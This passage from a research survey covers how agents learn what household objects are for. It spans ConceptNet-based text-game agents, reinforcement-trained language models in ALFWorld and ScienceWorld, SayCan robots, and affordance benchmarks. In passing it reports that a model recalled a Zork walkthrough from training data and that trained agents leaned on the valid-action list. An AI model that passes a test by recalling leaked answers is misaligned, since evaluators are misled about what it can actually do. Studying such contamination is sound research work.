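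Adding ConceptNet through the agents' word vectors was simpler and helped more. The ordinary agents started with GloVe vectors, which come from counting which words appear together in a large body of text. Replacing these with Numberbatch vectors, which combine text with ConceptNet, raised the basic agent's score on medium games with unseen objects from .52 to .80. Both agents chose from the same list of valid commands, so a shorter list cannot explain the gain. The Numberbatch vectors must have supplied some information about objects. When the researchers then added retrieved facts to the Numberbatch agent, the score fell in four of the six columns.

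The use of GloVe also means that no agent in the table learned from reward alone. Even the "text-only" agents began with information about how words are used in human writing, which placed "fork" near "spoon" before the first game. The experiment compares different ways of giving an agent human knowledge, so it cannot show how much an agent would have learned from reward without that knowledge.

### What the drop on unseen objects measures

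Scores on medium and hard games were lower for unseen objects than for seen ones. Murugesan and colleagues conclude that agents with and without added knowledge generalise about equally badly. The pattern is weaker on easy games, where DRRN and KG-A2C did slightly better with unseen objects.

The results for BERT, an early language model, cast doubt on the conclusion. The researchers did not tune BERT to the game. At each step, it picked the command it rated most likely to be the next sentence after the game's text. Training games had not made some objects more familiar to it than others, yet its score fell from .88 to .55 on medium games and from .52 to .27 on hard ones. Those drops are at least as large as the ones for the agent with retrieved facts, whose score fell from .78 to .56 and from .51 to .28.

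So the games with unseen objects were probably harder for other reasons. Each set had only five games of each size, so a few awkward ones could easily change the average. Perfect play on the medium games took 4.4 commands with unseen objects and 3.6 with seen ones, which suggests that the unseen games had more to put away. Some of the drop may still come from unfamiliar objects, but the experiment can't show how much. A better design would have trained two groups of agents on different sets of objects and tested both groups on every game, so that each game was familiar to one group and new to the other.

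BERT's results are also mixed evidence for reward training. It scored .88 on medium games with seen objects, better than any of the three text-only agents that had trained on those objects. It did worse on easy games, where training did help.

### When extra facts made the agent worse

A year before the AAAI version of the paper, some of the same researchers tried ConceptNet on a simpler kitchen game in *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*. The agent had to put away ten objects in a room that also contained five irrelevant ones. ConceptNet explicitly contained the facts needed, so the game favoured agents that used it.

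One agent received all the relevant links at the start of the game. Another received links only for things it had already come across. Over five runs of 500 training games each, the second agent beat both the first and an agent with no links. The paper's explanation is that receiving all the links at the start overwhelms the agent and leads it to explore in unhelpful directions.

The sets of retrieved facts were small enough for a person to take in easily. One example had just over 20 entries and about as many links. But a small network that learns from reward has to discover which links matter by trying them, so each irrelevant link adds training time, even if it is true. The later tidy-up experiments fit this account, since keeping only links between objects and places worked better than keeping every direct link.

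The same paper reports a task in which the facts did not help. In cooking games with one ingredient in one room, an agent that had both ConceptNet and its own running record of the game did worse than an agent with the game's true record. ConceptNet contained nothing relevant when the ingredient was already in the room. Even in harder versions, the game scatters ingredients at random, so knowing that milk is usually in the fridge would not help a player find it. Real-world knowledge can help in a game only if the author arranged the game's world in the same way.

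### An affordance or a household custom?

Murugesan and colleagues describe their game as a test of commonsense knowledge about objects, their attributes and their affordances, a term they define by quoting Gibson. But most wrong actions in the game are ones the objects allow, such as putting a dirty plate in the fridge or a cap in the shoe cabinet. The valid-action list includes these commands, and the game carries them out but gives no point, because the reward depends on what people usually do.

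Jansen and Côté (2022), in *TextWorldExpress*, a much faster rewrite of this and other text games, call the right places for objects "canonical locations". The term fits many of the goals better than "affordance" does. For example, the reference solution to one hard game puts a can opener in the kitchen cupboard, although the same room has a cutlery drawer. The drawer would hold it at least as well, and where people keep a can opener is a custom that varies between homes.

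Other goals depend on what the place does. A fridge keeps milk cold, a clothesline lets a skirt dry, and a washing machine cleans underpants. A player who knew what these things were for could work out the answer without being told where people put dirty underpants. Adjectives such as "wet" and "dirty" also make these goals harder to answer from a memorised word pair. Separate scores for the two kinds of goal would be useful, because an agent could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a language model might correctly predict that wet clothes need to dry but guess wrong about where a can opener goes.

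None of the goals requires a novel use. If the clothesline were missing, a person could hang a wet skirt over the back of a patio chair, but the game would not reward this. High scores are therefore evidence only about customs and usual uses.

### Language models on the same game

Jansen and Côté wrote in 2022 that an agent must rely on an outside knowledge base to do well on the test games, because training and testing use separate lists of objects. Language models, which already contain this knowledge, have since provided another route.

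*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of text games for testing language models, includes Jansen and Côté's version of the tidy-up game. Its results now cover models from 2026. The test is harder than it was for the earlier agents because the model must type its own commands without a list of valid actions. The prompt tells it only to finish the game with the highest score and to try typing "help" when stuck. But the model may also use 100 commands instead of 50, which makes the game easier.

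Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 100.0 across the 16 games in the TextWorldExpress group, with a single run of each, so it must have had full marks on the tidy-up game. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 98.6 over five runs, so it would have scored about 77 on the tidy-up game even if it lost points nowhere else. Lower averages are much less informative about the tidy-up game, because nine of the 16 games are versions of Simon Says, in which the player only has to repeat commands. GPT-5.4 averaged 94.7 and could have had almost any score on the tidy-up game. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, at the bottom of the ranking, averaged 0.0, so it failed at repeating commands as well as at tidying.

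The valid-action list helps language models too. In a separate set of cooking games, Cui and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-8B scored 18% with their minimal prompt and 39% when the prompt included the valid actions. The agents of 2020 had the list on every move and still left most of the objects out of place in the hard games.

The language models got no practice at the game before the test, so the knowledge they used to tidy up came from their earlier training. Some of it may have come from the game itself, because Murugesan and colleagues released their code publicly, and a model trained on text from the web could have read the list of objects and places. Cui and colleagues found clear signs of such recall in the older adventure games. On the first move of Zork I, GPT-6 Astra's summary of its reasoning included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". The tidy-up game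 rearranges its rooms and objects, so a memorised sequence of commands would be useless, but a memorised list of answers could still help. But most of the answers are ordinary facts that a model would find in many stories and housekeeping guides.

The limit of 100 commands also leaves room for trial and error. A methodical player could finish an easy or medium game in well under 50 commands without knowing anything about the objects. Counting commands, as Murugesan and colleagues did for people, would distinguish a model that takes dirty underpants straight to the washing machine from one that tries the shelf and the bench first.

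## Language models trained by reinforcement in text households

The language models that tidied the TextWorldExpress houses had not practised the game. Other researchers have trained language models in text households by rewarding them for finishing chores, and success rates often rise from under a fifth of games to more than nine tenths. Older agents had to learn from reward that sinks clean things, but a pretrained model has read about sinks many thousands of times, so it has little left to learn from reward about their usual use. Reward can still change which commands the model types, how it searches a room, and whether it keeps track of what it has done.

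### Reward on top of reading

An early version of this training comes from Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They used FLAN-T5, a small language model by current standards, and gave it a prompt p containing the goal, a description of what the agent could see, and the possible commands. The model scored each command by how likely it was to write that command's words, w₁ to wₙ, after the prompt:

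P(a | p) = P(w₁ | p) · P(w₂ | p, w₁) · … · P(wₙ | p, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The agent sampled its next command according to these scores. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then adjusted the language model itself, making commands more likely if they did better than a small added network had predicted.

Because of this scoring rule, a model trained on ordinary prose scores *dry plate with towel* above *dry plate with candle* from the start, whereas the older agents started with random weights.

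Carta and colleagues aim for "functional grounding", which means fitting a model's handling of words to how a particular environment behaves, so that the model can predict and control what happens there. The environment need not resemble the human one. Theirs was a grid world with six commands (turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle) and tasks about space and navigation. They asked whether the trained model could cope with new objects, but an object in such a world is mostly something to find and fetch. Studying whether models learn what objects are for requires a richer environment, and most later studies use one of two.

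### Four tools in a text house

In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built text games that match the rooms of a 3D household simulator. In the six types of task, the agent must put an object somewhere, put two objects somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool an object and then put it somewhere. The 120 rooms are divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms.

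ALFWorld agents train on up to 3,553 games. The 140 "seen" test games take place in rooms from training, with the objects moved, and the 134 "unseen" games take place in new rooms with different layouts. In Murugesan and colleagues' tidy-up game, "unseen" referred to objects, but here it refers to rooms, so an agent tested in an unseen kitchen may have cleaned hundreds of bowls in other kitchens.

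In one of the unseen games, the agent must clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. It has to search the cabinets until it finds a bowl, take it to the sink, clean it with a single command, and carry it back. The only fact it needs about what objects are for is that sinks clean things. Across all six of ALFWorld's task types, the agent needs only four such facts: sinks clean, microwaves heat, fridges cool and desk lamps give light. All four appear in the text any language model is trained on. Most of the difficulty is in finding things and doing the steps in order.

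*ScienceWorld* (2022) introduced a text game of the same name, with 30 tasks on 10 topics from elementary science. It simulates heat, electrical circuits, chemical reactions and living things. *Sub-goal Distillation* (2024) reports that the game has 10 locations, more than 200 types of object and 25 command templates. A task might be to boil water, and the agent earns a score from 0 to 100 depending on how far it gets. Objects have properties such as temperature and conductivity, and *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) gives *use thermometer on beaker* as a typical command. Because properties such as conductivity determine whether an unfamiliar object will suit a task, ScienceWorld comes closer than ALFWorld to testing whether an agent can work out what objects are for.

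In the 2022 experiments, small, simple agents beat language models with billions of parameters that had learned by copying correct solutions. Carta and colleagues took this as evidence that a model has to interact with an environment to become competent in it.

### Scores before and after training

Most recent studies use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model plays the same game several times and training favours successful attempts over failed ones. A refinement called GiGPO also compares steps taken from the same situation, so a good command in a failed game can still get credit.

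*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, the study that solved ALFWorld with a fixed search order, also tested released models before and after GiGPO. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) and *State2State* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made similar comparisons with GRPO. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has one model play three roles. One chooses the next subtask, another types the commands, and the third keeps a short written summary of progress so that the model never has to reread the whole game history.

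| Study | Model | ALFWorld before | ALFWorld after | ScienceWorld before | ScienceWorld after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Task Success* | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7 | 91.8 | – | – |
| *Reinforcement World Model Learning* | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.0 | 81.0 | – | – |
| Lei and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 33.5 | 86.1 | 23.6 | 49.6 |
| Lei and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 92.4 | 31.5 | 52.1 |
| Zhen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 5.2 | 97.0 | 17.7 | 75.2 |

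Figures are percentages of games solved. The rows for *Rethinking Task Success* and for Zhen and colleagues cover only unseen games, and the other rows average results on seen and unseen games. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the result in the last row. Zhen and colleagues first trained their model to copy expert solutions, and they report that this step alone beat earlier methods. They then used reinforcement learning on a stored collection of games instead of fresh play.

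The highest ALFWorld score in this group of studies is 98.2%, from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *DPEPO*. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B acts in up to four identical copies of the room at once and succeeds if it finishes the task in any of them. It can look in four cupboards in the time another agent looks in one. This is a large advantage in a game about finding things, but an agent in a real kitchen would not have it. Among agents limited to one room, Lei and colleagues reached 97.5% by adding a preparatory stage before the reward training, and *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 96.1% with a new training schedule. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a model with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 94.0% with a reward that also encouraged exploring new situations.

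These refinements improve how the agent explores or how training assigns credit to each step. None gives the agent new information about bowls or microwaves, yet together they account for Qwen2.5-7B's rise from the high seventies with plain GRPO to the high nineties.

Comparisons with larger models support the same conclusion. Under the 30-step limit of *Reinforcement World Model Learning*, GPT-5 without any training on the game solved 49.3% of ALFWorld games, while the trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 81.0%. The small model is unlikely to know more than GPT-5 about what sinks are for, but it has experience of this particular game. Scores from different studies are hard to compare, however. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), *From Word to World*, GPT-5 solved 91% under a different set-up.

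### Rewarding good predictions

An agent that knows what a command will do can choose better commands. *Reinforcement World Model Learning* turns this idea into a training stage that uses no information about whether the agent finished its task. The untrained model first plays the training games, producing a record of each situation, the command it chose, and the message the game returned. Training then shows the model a situation and a command and has it reason about and predict the next message. A separate program converts the predicted message ŝ and the real one s into vectors, E(ŝ) and E(s), and measures the distance between them:

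d = 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s))

The model earns a reward of 1 if d falls below a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it needs to get the meaning right but not the exact words. Training mostly leaves out messages that are too easy to predict.

The prediction stage alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. A control trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting reached 15.1%, so most of the gain came from learning to predict. Further training with ordinary rewards for finishing tasks raised the rate to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% without the prediction stage.

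The model's mistakes are partial evidence of what it learned about the household. Before training, 43.2% of its commands were invalid in the situation where it gave them. The share of commands that were invalid or wasted, such as looking around again, fell from 59.3% to 39.5% after the prediction stage. The study's example of better judgement is that the trained model expects to find a knife on the countertop. This is useful knowledge about where knives are in this game, but it doesn't include what they are for.

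Lei and colleagues' preparatory stage also uses no human-made tasks. A program takes random valid actions and records the messages it reaches, and the model must then reach one of those messages from the same start. Before any training on ordinary tasks, this stage raised Qwen3-4B's score from 33.5% to 44.9% on ALFWorld, though its score on ScienceWorld fell from 23.6% to 21.0%. For both models on both games, the preparatory stage followed by ordinary reward training gave better results than reward training alone.

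Language models can also be trained to simulate the game itself, as text world models. *From Word to World* trained Qwen2.5-7B on 40,000 recorded games and tested whether it could predict the game's exact next message. It was right 99.9% of the time on ALFWorld and 98.6% on ScienceWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without this training, was right 64.7% and 56.8% of the time, or 77.0% and 73.1% after seeing three examples. GPT-4o also played inside the trained model. When its commands were replayed in the real ALFWorld, 57.4% of the games succeeded, almost the same as the 58.0% it achieved by playing directly.

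Perfect prediction in these two games does not necessarily show a thorough understanding of household objects, because the model had to learn only a small set of fixed rules and sentence templates and also received a full description of the starting state. Accuracy fell to 70.6% on TextWorld, which does not reveal the full starting state and can describe the same situation in several ways. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a language model can also write the game's rules as a program and use it to make the predictions. Less regular worlds are harder. In *World Agent* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had eight models keep a simulated world's records correct as a story unfolded, and all of them were weakest at relating cause and effect correctly.

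Prediction can help an agent even without training. Lu, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) kept every model's parameters frozen in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*. At each step, their agent proposes several commands, predicts the message each would produce, and gives each predicted result a cost Cₖ from 0 to 100. It then weights the commands in proportion to exp(−Cₖ/λ), where λ = 10. With two commands that have costs of 20 and 40, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The agent takes these weights into account when choosing a command, and it keeps written notes on what worked.

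With ordinary prompting, Gemma-4-26B solved 20.1% of ALFWorld games on the first try, and with this procedure it solved 65.7%. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 14.9% to 28.4%, but did slightly worse on ScienceWorld. Gemma's gain is as large as some gains from reward training, even though its parameters did not change. The notes may have taught it things about the game, but it must have already known what microwaves do.

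### Reading the room or reading the list

Trained agents may also succeed while paying little attention to the household. *Rethinking Task Success* gives its agents both descriptions and a list of valid actions, and tests which they rely on. The Qwen2.5-7B agent trained with GiGPO still solved 74.6% of unseen games with only the list and blank descriptions. This resembles the result of the hash experiment, although this agent could understand language.

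With the descriptions restored and misleading entries added to the list, the agent solved 83.6%. With the descriptions removed and the misleading entries still in the list, it solved 23.9%. The agent used whichever source was available and got most of what it needed from the list.

The agent also rarely reacted when an action had no effect. In one test, each action on an object, such as cleaning a bowl, failed with a probability of 0.3, and the game reported that nothing had happened. The agent repeated the failed command in only 13 of 403 cases. Knowing that a sink cleans a bowl should include checking whether the bowl is now clean. But commands never fail this way in the training games, so the agent had no chance to learn to check. The study suggests training a control agent on games where they do.

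### Tasks the training left out

An agent that had learned about objects in general should manage a new kind of chore. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* that the standard test games can't show this, because they have the same kinds of task as the training games. Their Qwen2.5-7B, trained to copy expert solutions without any reward, solved 94.1% of ALFWorld's unseen games. They then divided the kinds of task into easy and hard, trained models only on the easy ones, and tested them on both, so an agent might practise cleaning and then have to heat something.

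| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Hard tasks, trained with retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6 | 34.4 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3 | 21.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6 | 1.6 | 73.8 |

The figures are ALFWorld success rates. For the last column, the model had two recordings of similar games in its prompt during training and two relevant recordings during the test.

Ministral's training text certainly included the fact that microwaves heat food, but the model failed two thirds of the hard tasks, probably because training on the easy ones had taught it to repeat their routines. Two recordings restored most of the lost performance. The recordings also show which appliance to use, so they do not prove that the model was missing the routine rather than knowledge of the appliance. But the model more likely needed to see how to type the command in this game than to be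 reminded what a microwave is for.

Ferraz and colleagues trained by imitation, so their result applies only indirectly to agents that learn from reward. ScienceWorld provides some direct evidence because it has separate test games for unfamiliar categories of task. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-7B trained with GiGPO solved 53.4% of games from familiar categories and 25.8% from unfamiliar ones. The success rate of their own agent fell less, from 66.6% to 51.0%. Reward-trained agents therefore transfer some of what they learn to new kinds of task, but much of their improvement is limited to the kinds they trained on.

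### Rules that disagree with the books

Rules that a model could not have read about show most clearly what reward teaches, and ALFWorld has a few by accident. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) has agents write down lessons from play, and keeps only those that would still hold if every object moved. For example, an agent can cool something with the fridge while the fridge door is shut, and can clean something with the sink in one command without putting it in. An agent that learns these lessons will play better but know nothing more about real fridges, and the lesson about the door is false of them.

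*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) contains 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The model plays each game five or ten times, and in half the games the characters, objects or layout change while the rule stays the same. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 out of 100 across its attempts, and its later attempts scored 23 points higher than its early ones. In a separate test where it kept no record of earlier attempts, Claude Opus 5 did not improve.

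Current models can learn from the consequences of their actions that something works in a way no book describes, and can sometimes apply the discovery to a rearranged game. They did this by consulting a record of their own attempts, without reward changing their parameters. The games involved things like a king's food preferences rather than household objects such as towels and sinks. In the household studies where reward did change the parameters, objects kept the names and uses the model would expect.

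### Whether any of it leaves the game

If practice in text households taught models about objects, they should answer questions about objects better afterwards. The closest test is *Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), which trained language models on records of planned tasks and random exploration in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Performance on 18 other tasks improved by 64% on average. The training covered planning, keeping track of things and the fact that hidden objects still exist, so the average does not show how much the models learned about what objects are for. Language models in 2023 also had more room for improvement than later ones.

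Evidence from reward training is thinner. *Reinforcement World Model Learning* retested Qwen2.5-7B after the prediction stage on ALFWorld. Its score fell from 77.3 to 74.9 on a broad test of general knowledge and from 32.8 to 28.8 on a hard science test, while its score on one mathematics test did not change. These losses are modest, and the tests measure little about household objects, but they show no general gain. In *GlyphBench* (2026), training on a mixture of 100 games improved reasoning outside the games, and it helped more on algebra and graph problems than training on mathematics or code. Lei and colleagues found that practice at reaching target states in ScienceWorld improved performance in ALFWorld more than practice on ScienceWorld's ordinary tasks did. Skill at exploring and planning seems to transfer between environments, so it is a likely explanation for gains in new games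 too.

### Telling knowledge from better play

An untrained model can lose a household game because it doesn't know what cleans a bowl, can't find the bowl, or types commands that the game rejects. *Rethinking Task Success* includes a test that helps separate these causes. When the researchers told untrained Qwen2.5-7B a correct location for the object it needed, its success rate on unseen games rose from 18.7% to 36.6%, so finding the object was only part of the problem. The same hint raised the trained model's rate from 91.8% to 99.3%, which means most of its few remaining failures came from not finding the object.

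A fuller experiment would give the model the location of every object and an accurate record of its actions, as Adhikari and colleagues did for an older agent, and would remove the list of valid actions. The remaining mistakes would mostly be in choosing objects and phrasing commands, and a few recorded games could teach the phrasing. The test games should include tools missing from training, such as a hairdryer for a model that had only dried things with towels. Researchers would also ask the model what each tool can do, outside the game, before and after training. A model that answered correctly before training but used the tool only afterwards would have learned to act on information it already had.

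Changing a rule in the training games would show whether reward can teach a model an affordance that it did not learn from reading. For example, wet plates could dry only when they touch metal. The model would then be tested without the pans and trays it had trained with, and it would fail if it had only memorised winning commands. If it instead chose a colander it had never met in the game over a dishcloth, it would have learned something from reward that it could not have learned from reading. Asking it afterwards how to dry a plate at home would show whether it applied the rule only to the game.

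## Carrying knowledge from text into simulated and physical bodies

A trained language model can complete more than 90% of the chores in ALFWorld, but it does so by typing commands, without seeing or handling objects. Researchers have tested how much knowledge from text helps an agent that has a body, first in simulated houses and then in real kitchens.

### Training in text, then acting in a 3D house

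Shridhar and colleagues paired ALFWorld's text games with a 3D simulator, where an agent receives pictures and moves in small steps and turns. Their agent, BUTLER, has three components. A text agent reads descriptions and types commands. A vision module detects objects in the picture and puts their names into a stock sentence, such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1". A controller turns each command into movements.

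Only the text agent learns from the text games, and it receives no images. The vision module learned separately, from pictures of the training rooms. The controller follows programmed rules to plan the shortest path between furniture and appliances, using a map it has from the start. The simulator's interface handles picking things up, so the text agent has to decide to take a bowl to the sink but doesn't have to learn how to hold it.

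Shridhar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning first, but the agent had to write its commands word by word, and the chance of producing a valid ten-word command at random was about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. They then trained the agent to imitate a rule-based expert while it played, so the experiment is not evidence about learning from reward. The agent also started with word vectors from a pretrained language model, which gave it some knowledge from human writing before its first game.

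To test whether text was useful for practice, researchers trained an agent for 50,000 games in text only, in 3D scenes only, or in a mixture of the two. They then tested all three versions in the 3D scenes, with perfect object detection and instant movement between places. In new rooms, the text-trained agent solved 34.3% of the tasks and the 3D-trained agent 23.1%. In rooms from training, the text-trained agent solved 27.1% and the 3D-trained agent 33.6%. The mixture did no better than 3D training in either kind of room. Text training also ran about seven times as fast as 3D training.

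In new rooms, the text-trained agent completed 46 of 134 tasks, while the 3D-trained agent completed 31. Each figure is the agent's best score at any point in training, so the lead is only suggestive. Shridhar and colleagues think that 3D training ties the agent to the rooms it has seen, while text lets it learn the task without physical mishaps. But the 3D-trained agent gained little physical experience, because it too had a perfect detector and jumped from place to place.

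### Seeing, moving and deciding

A second set of results shows where the text-trained agent failed. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, and each column reports the best of eight training runs, chosen by performance in the text games.

| Test | Rooms from training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text games | 40 | 35 |
| 3D scenes, with perfect vision and instant movement | 37 | 26 |
| 3D scenes, with BUTLER's own vision and controller | 19 | 10 |
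| The same, with goals in people's own words | 8 | 3 |

In new rooms, the agent failed 65% of the tasks in the text game because it chose or worded its commands badly. Its failure rate was 9 percentage points higher in the 3D simulator, even with perfect vision. Object sizes explain part of that increase. The text game lets the agent put certain objects into any container, but in the simulator a large pot may not fit in the microwave. The text game therefore leaves out a limit on what the microwave can hold.

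Real vision and movement lowered success by another 16 points, because the detector missed objects and the agent bumped into things. The main source of the loss varied by chore. For heating something in a new room, separately trained agents solved 83% in text, 60% with perfect vision and 16% with BUTLER's own vision and controller, so seeing and moving caused most of the loss. For cooling, the figures were 91%, 27% and 19%, so most of the loss came with the switch from text to the simulated 3D world.

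Language models now solve far more of the text games than this agent did, so deciding what to do would no longer be the main source of failure. A model trained on a wide range of text may also infer that a pot is too big for a microwave. But better commands can't prevent a collision or a missed mug.

### Multiplying usefulness by feasibility

A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, but a robot may not have one or be able to operate it. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* with SayCan, a system they ran on a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper in an office kitchen. Its language model, PaLM, works only with text.

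SayCan does not let PaLM write its own plan. It holds a fixed list of the robot's skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". PaLM scores how likely each description is as the next step towards the person's request. For every skill, SayCan also estimates the probability that the robot would succeed if it tried that skill now. It multiplies the two:

score = P(description | request, steps so far) × P(success | current state, description)

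The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, SayCan adds it to the steps so far, and the process repeats until "done" scores highest.

For picking things up, the success estimate comes from a network that takes the camera image as input. Ahn and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning in a simulator, giving a reward of 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward is therefore the probability of success. The raw values v needed rescaling, so SayCan uses (v − 0.2) / 0.3, cut off at 0 and 1.

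Suppose someone asks a robot for something to clean up a spilled soda. The robot is beside the table, and the sponge is out of view on a counter five metres away. The language scores and raw values are invented, but the rest follows SayCan's settings.

| Skill | Language score | Success estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
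| Find an orange soda | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The language model gives its highest score to picking up the sponge. But the camera shows no sponge, so the network's raw value for that skill is only 0.23, which rescales to 0.10. The estimate for finding an object depends on its distance, here falling evenly from 1 at 0 metres to 0 at 100 metres. The robot therefore selects "find a sponge" and drives to the counter. Once the sponge is in view, the raw value for picking it up might rise to 0.47, which rescales to 0.90, and the robot selects that skill next.

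A demonstration page from Google Research gives "find a sponge" a combined score of 1.00 and "find an orange soda" 0.14 for a similar request. When the person asks for a replacement drink instead, "find an orange soda" scores 1.00. The robot's abilities are the same in both cases, so the change must come from the language model.

SayCan separates two kinds of knowledge that a single success rate would combine. PaLM learned from human writing that sponges clean up spills, and it would score the sponge just as highly for a robot with no arm. The success estimate contains no information about spills, but it depends on the robot's gripper and what is in front of its camera. An affordance, in Gibson's sense, is relative to the agent's body, and SayCan learns this body-dependent part from practice with a body.

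### What each part contributed

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct plan for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, it planned correctly for 81%, only slightly fewer, but carried out just 60%.

Without the success estimates, PaLM chose from the same list of skills and planned 67% of the requests correctly. The estimates roughly halved the errors, from 33% to 16%, although the paper's introduction describes them as nearly doubling performance. The largest improvement came on 11 requests that tested whether the system took account of the robot's situation, such as already holding the can it has to put on the counter. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, and PaLM alone planned two.

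With FLAN, an older and smaller language model, the same robot planned 70% of the requests and carried out 61%. When the researchers removed the language model and gave each request directly to the network that moves the arm, the robot completed none of them.

The fixed list of skills resembles the valid-action list in text games, since it rules out vacuuming and calling a cleaner in advance. However, it leaves every object in the kitchen as a candidate, so the language model still has to choose the sponge.

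The robot contributes less learned knowledge than SayCan's formula suggests, because only the estimates for picking things up came from learning. SayCan always sets the estimate for putting something down to 1, so in the worked example only the low language score stops the robot from trying to put down a sponge it does not have. It also treats every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot is next to a drawer. SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but carried out only a third, mostly because the robot did not open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. PaLM's training on text was enough to put the steps in the right order, but it did not help the robot physically move the drawer.

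To teach the arm, people steered ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations over 11 months, and Ahn and colleagues added 12,000 successful attempts that the robots had made by themselves. The experiment did not include a comparison robot that learned the same movements without help from language, so it does not show whether reading can shorten practice at gripping.

Later systems combine language with images or movement in a single network. *Embodied Reasoning Through Planning with Language and Vision Foundation Models* (Xia, 2023) describes PaLM-E, which takes in images as well as text, and RT-2, a vision-language model that writes the robot's movements as strings of numbers. RT-2 learned from web data and from data collected by 13 robots over 17 months. A single network may well work better, but researchers can't easily tell whether its success comes from text, pictures or practice unless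 they also train versions that lack one of them.

### Robots that scoop, push and cut

SayCan's robot practised with its own gripper. Describing a robot's body to a model and asking what the robot could do would take less work, but people mostly write about, and photograph, what humans can do with objects.

Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 using images as well as text. Each prompt described one of six cylindrical robots, 0.3 metres wide and 0.5 metres tall, with a single ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. The models had to list the objects in the picture that the robot could use its ability on, and the researchers compared these lists with people's labels for 100 kinds of object.

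The researchers scored the answers with F1, which is 1 for a perfect list and falls with every wrong inclusion or omission. Gemini did best on the six robots, with an average of 0.50. On a humanoid robot with human abilities, included for comparison, Claude averaged 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. The humanoid scores are probably too low, because models often listed actions such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed toy, which are true affordances but were not among the three being scored.

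A short description of the body helped. The models recognised pushing much more often for the robot built to push than for the humanoid, and offered fewer actions the robot could not perform. Their most common mistake was leaving out objects the robot could use, especially unfamiliar ones such as construction materials.

Some errors involved a robot's physical limits. The lifting robot could lift only objects it could get underneath, yet Claude and GPT-5 listed objects lying on the ground. Only one kind of object in the collection could be lifted this way, so this test mostly measured false alarms. The cutting robot could cut paper, plastic or wood, but the models also listed a screwdriver and a paint pot.

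In a small further test on footage from real robots, naming a task raised the average for the six robots by 0.03 to 0.1, as Lynn's account of goals would predict. However, Jones and colleagues have not yet built the six tools, so the correct answers are people's judgements and no robot has tried to scoop or cut anything.

### Whether the action would work

An object that generally affords an action may not allow it in a particular situation. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tested vision-language models separately on objects' properties, their affordances, and the constraints that can prevent an action, such as a plate being upside down when someone wants to put food on it. The test did not involve a particular body, apart from some photographs taken from a humanoid robot's viewpoint.

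The best average on affordances was 41%, even though a model needed to name only one correct affordance. Almost no model named all the correct ones. One annotator chose up to three affordances for each kind of object, so some of the mismatch may come from disagreement about which uses count.

The models did worse on constraints. In simulated scenes where an object could not rest where the instruction said to put it, 14 of 17 models scored zero from all three camera angles. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would have scored about half, so either the models nearly always assumed that the action would work or the scoring also required the right reason. The best score on questions about the real humanoid's surroundings was 24.5%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

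*SceneTeract* (Maillard, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models and checked their answers against measurements. A model broke everyday activities, such as opening a cabinet and then watching television, into single actions. For each action, a geometry program then checked whether the person could get to the object in a 3D room, reach it, open its door without hitting something, and see it. When people reviewed 100 of these checks, they agreed with 91 of the final verdicts.

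The bodies here were those of an adult, a child and a wheelchair user. Across 1,132 furnished living and dining rooms, the adult could complete 59.0% of the activities, the child 66.0% and the wheelchair user 42.5%. The child did better than the adult partly because it could get through more gaps between the furniture.

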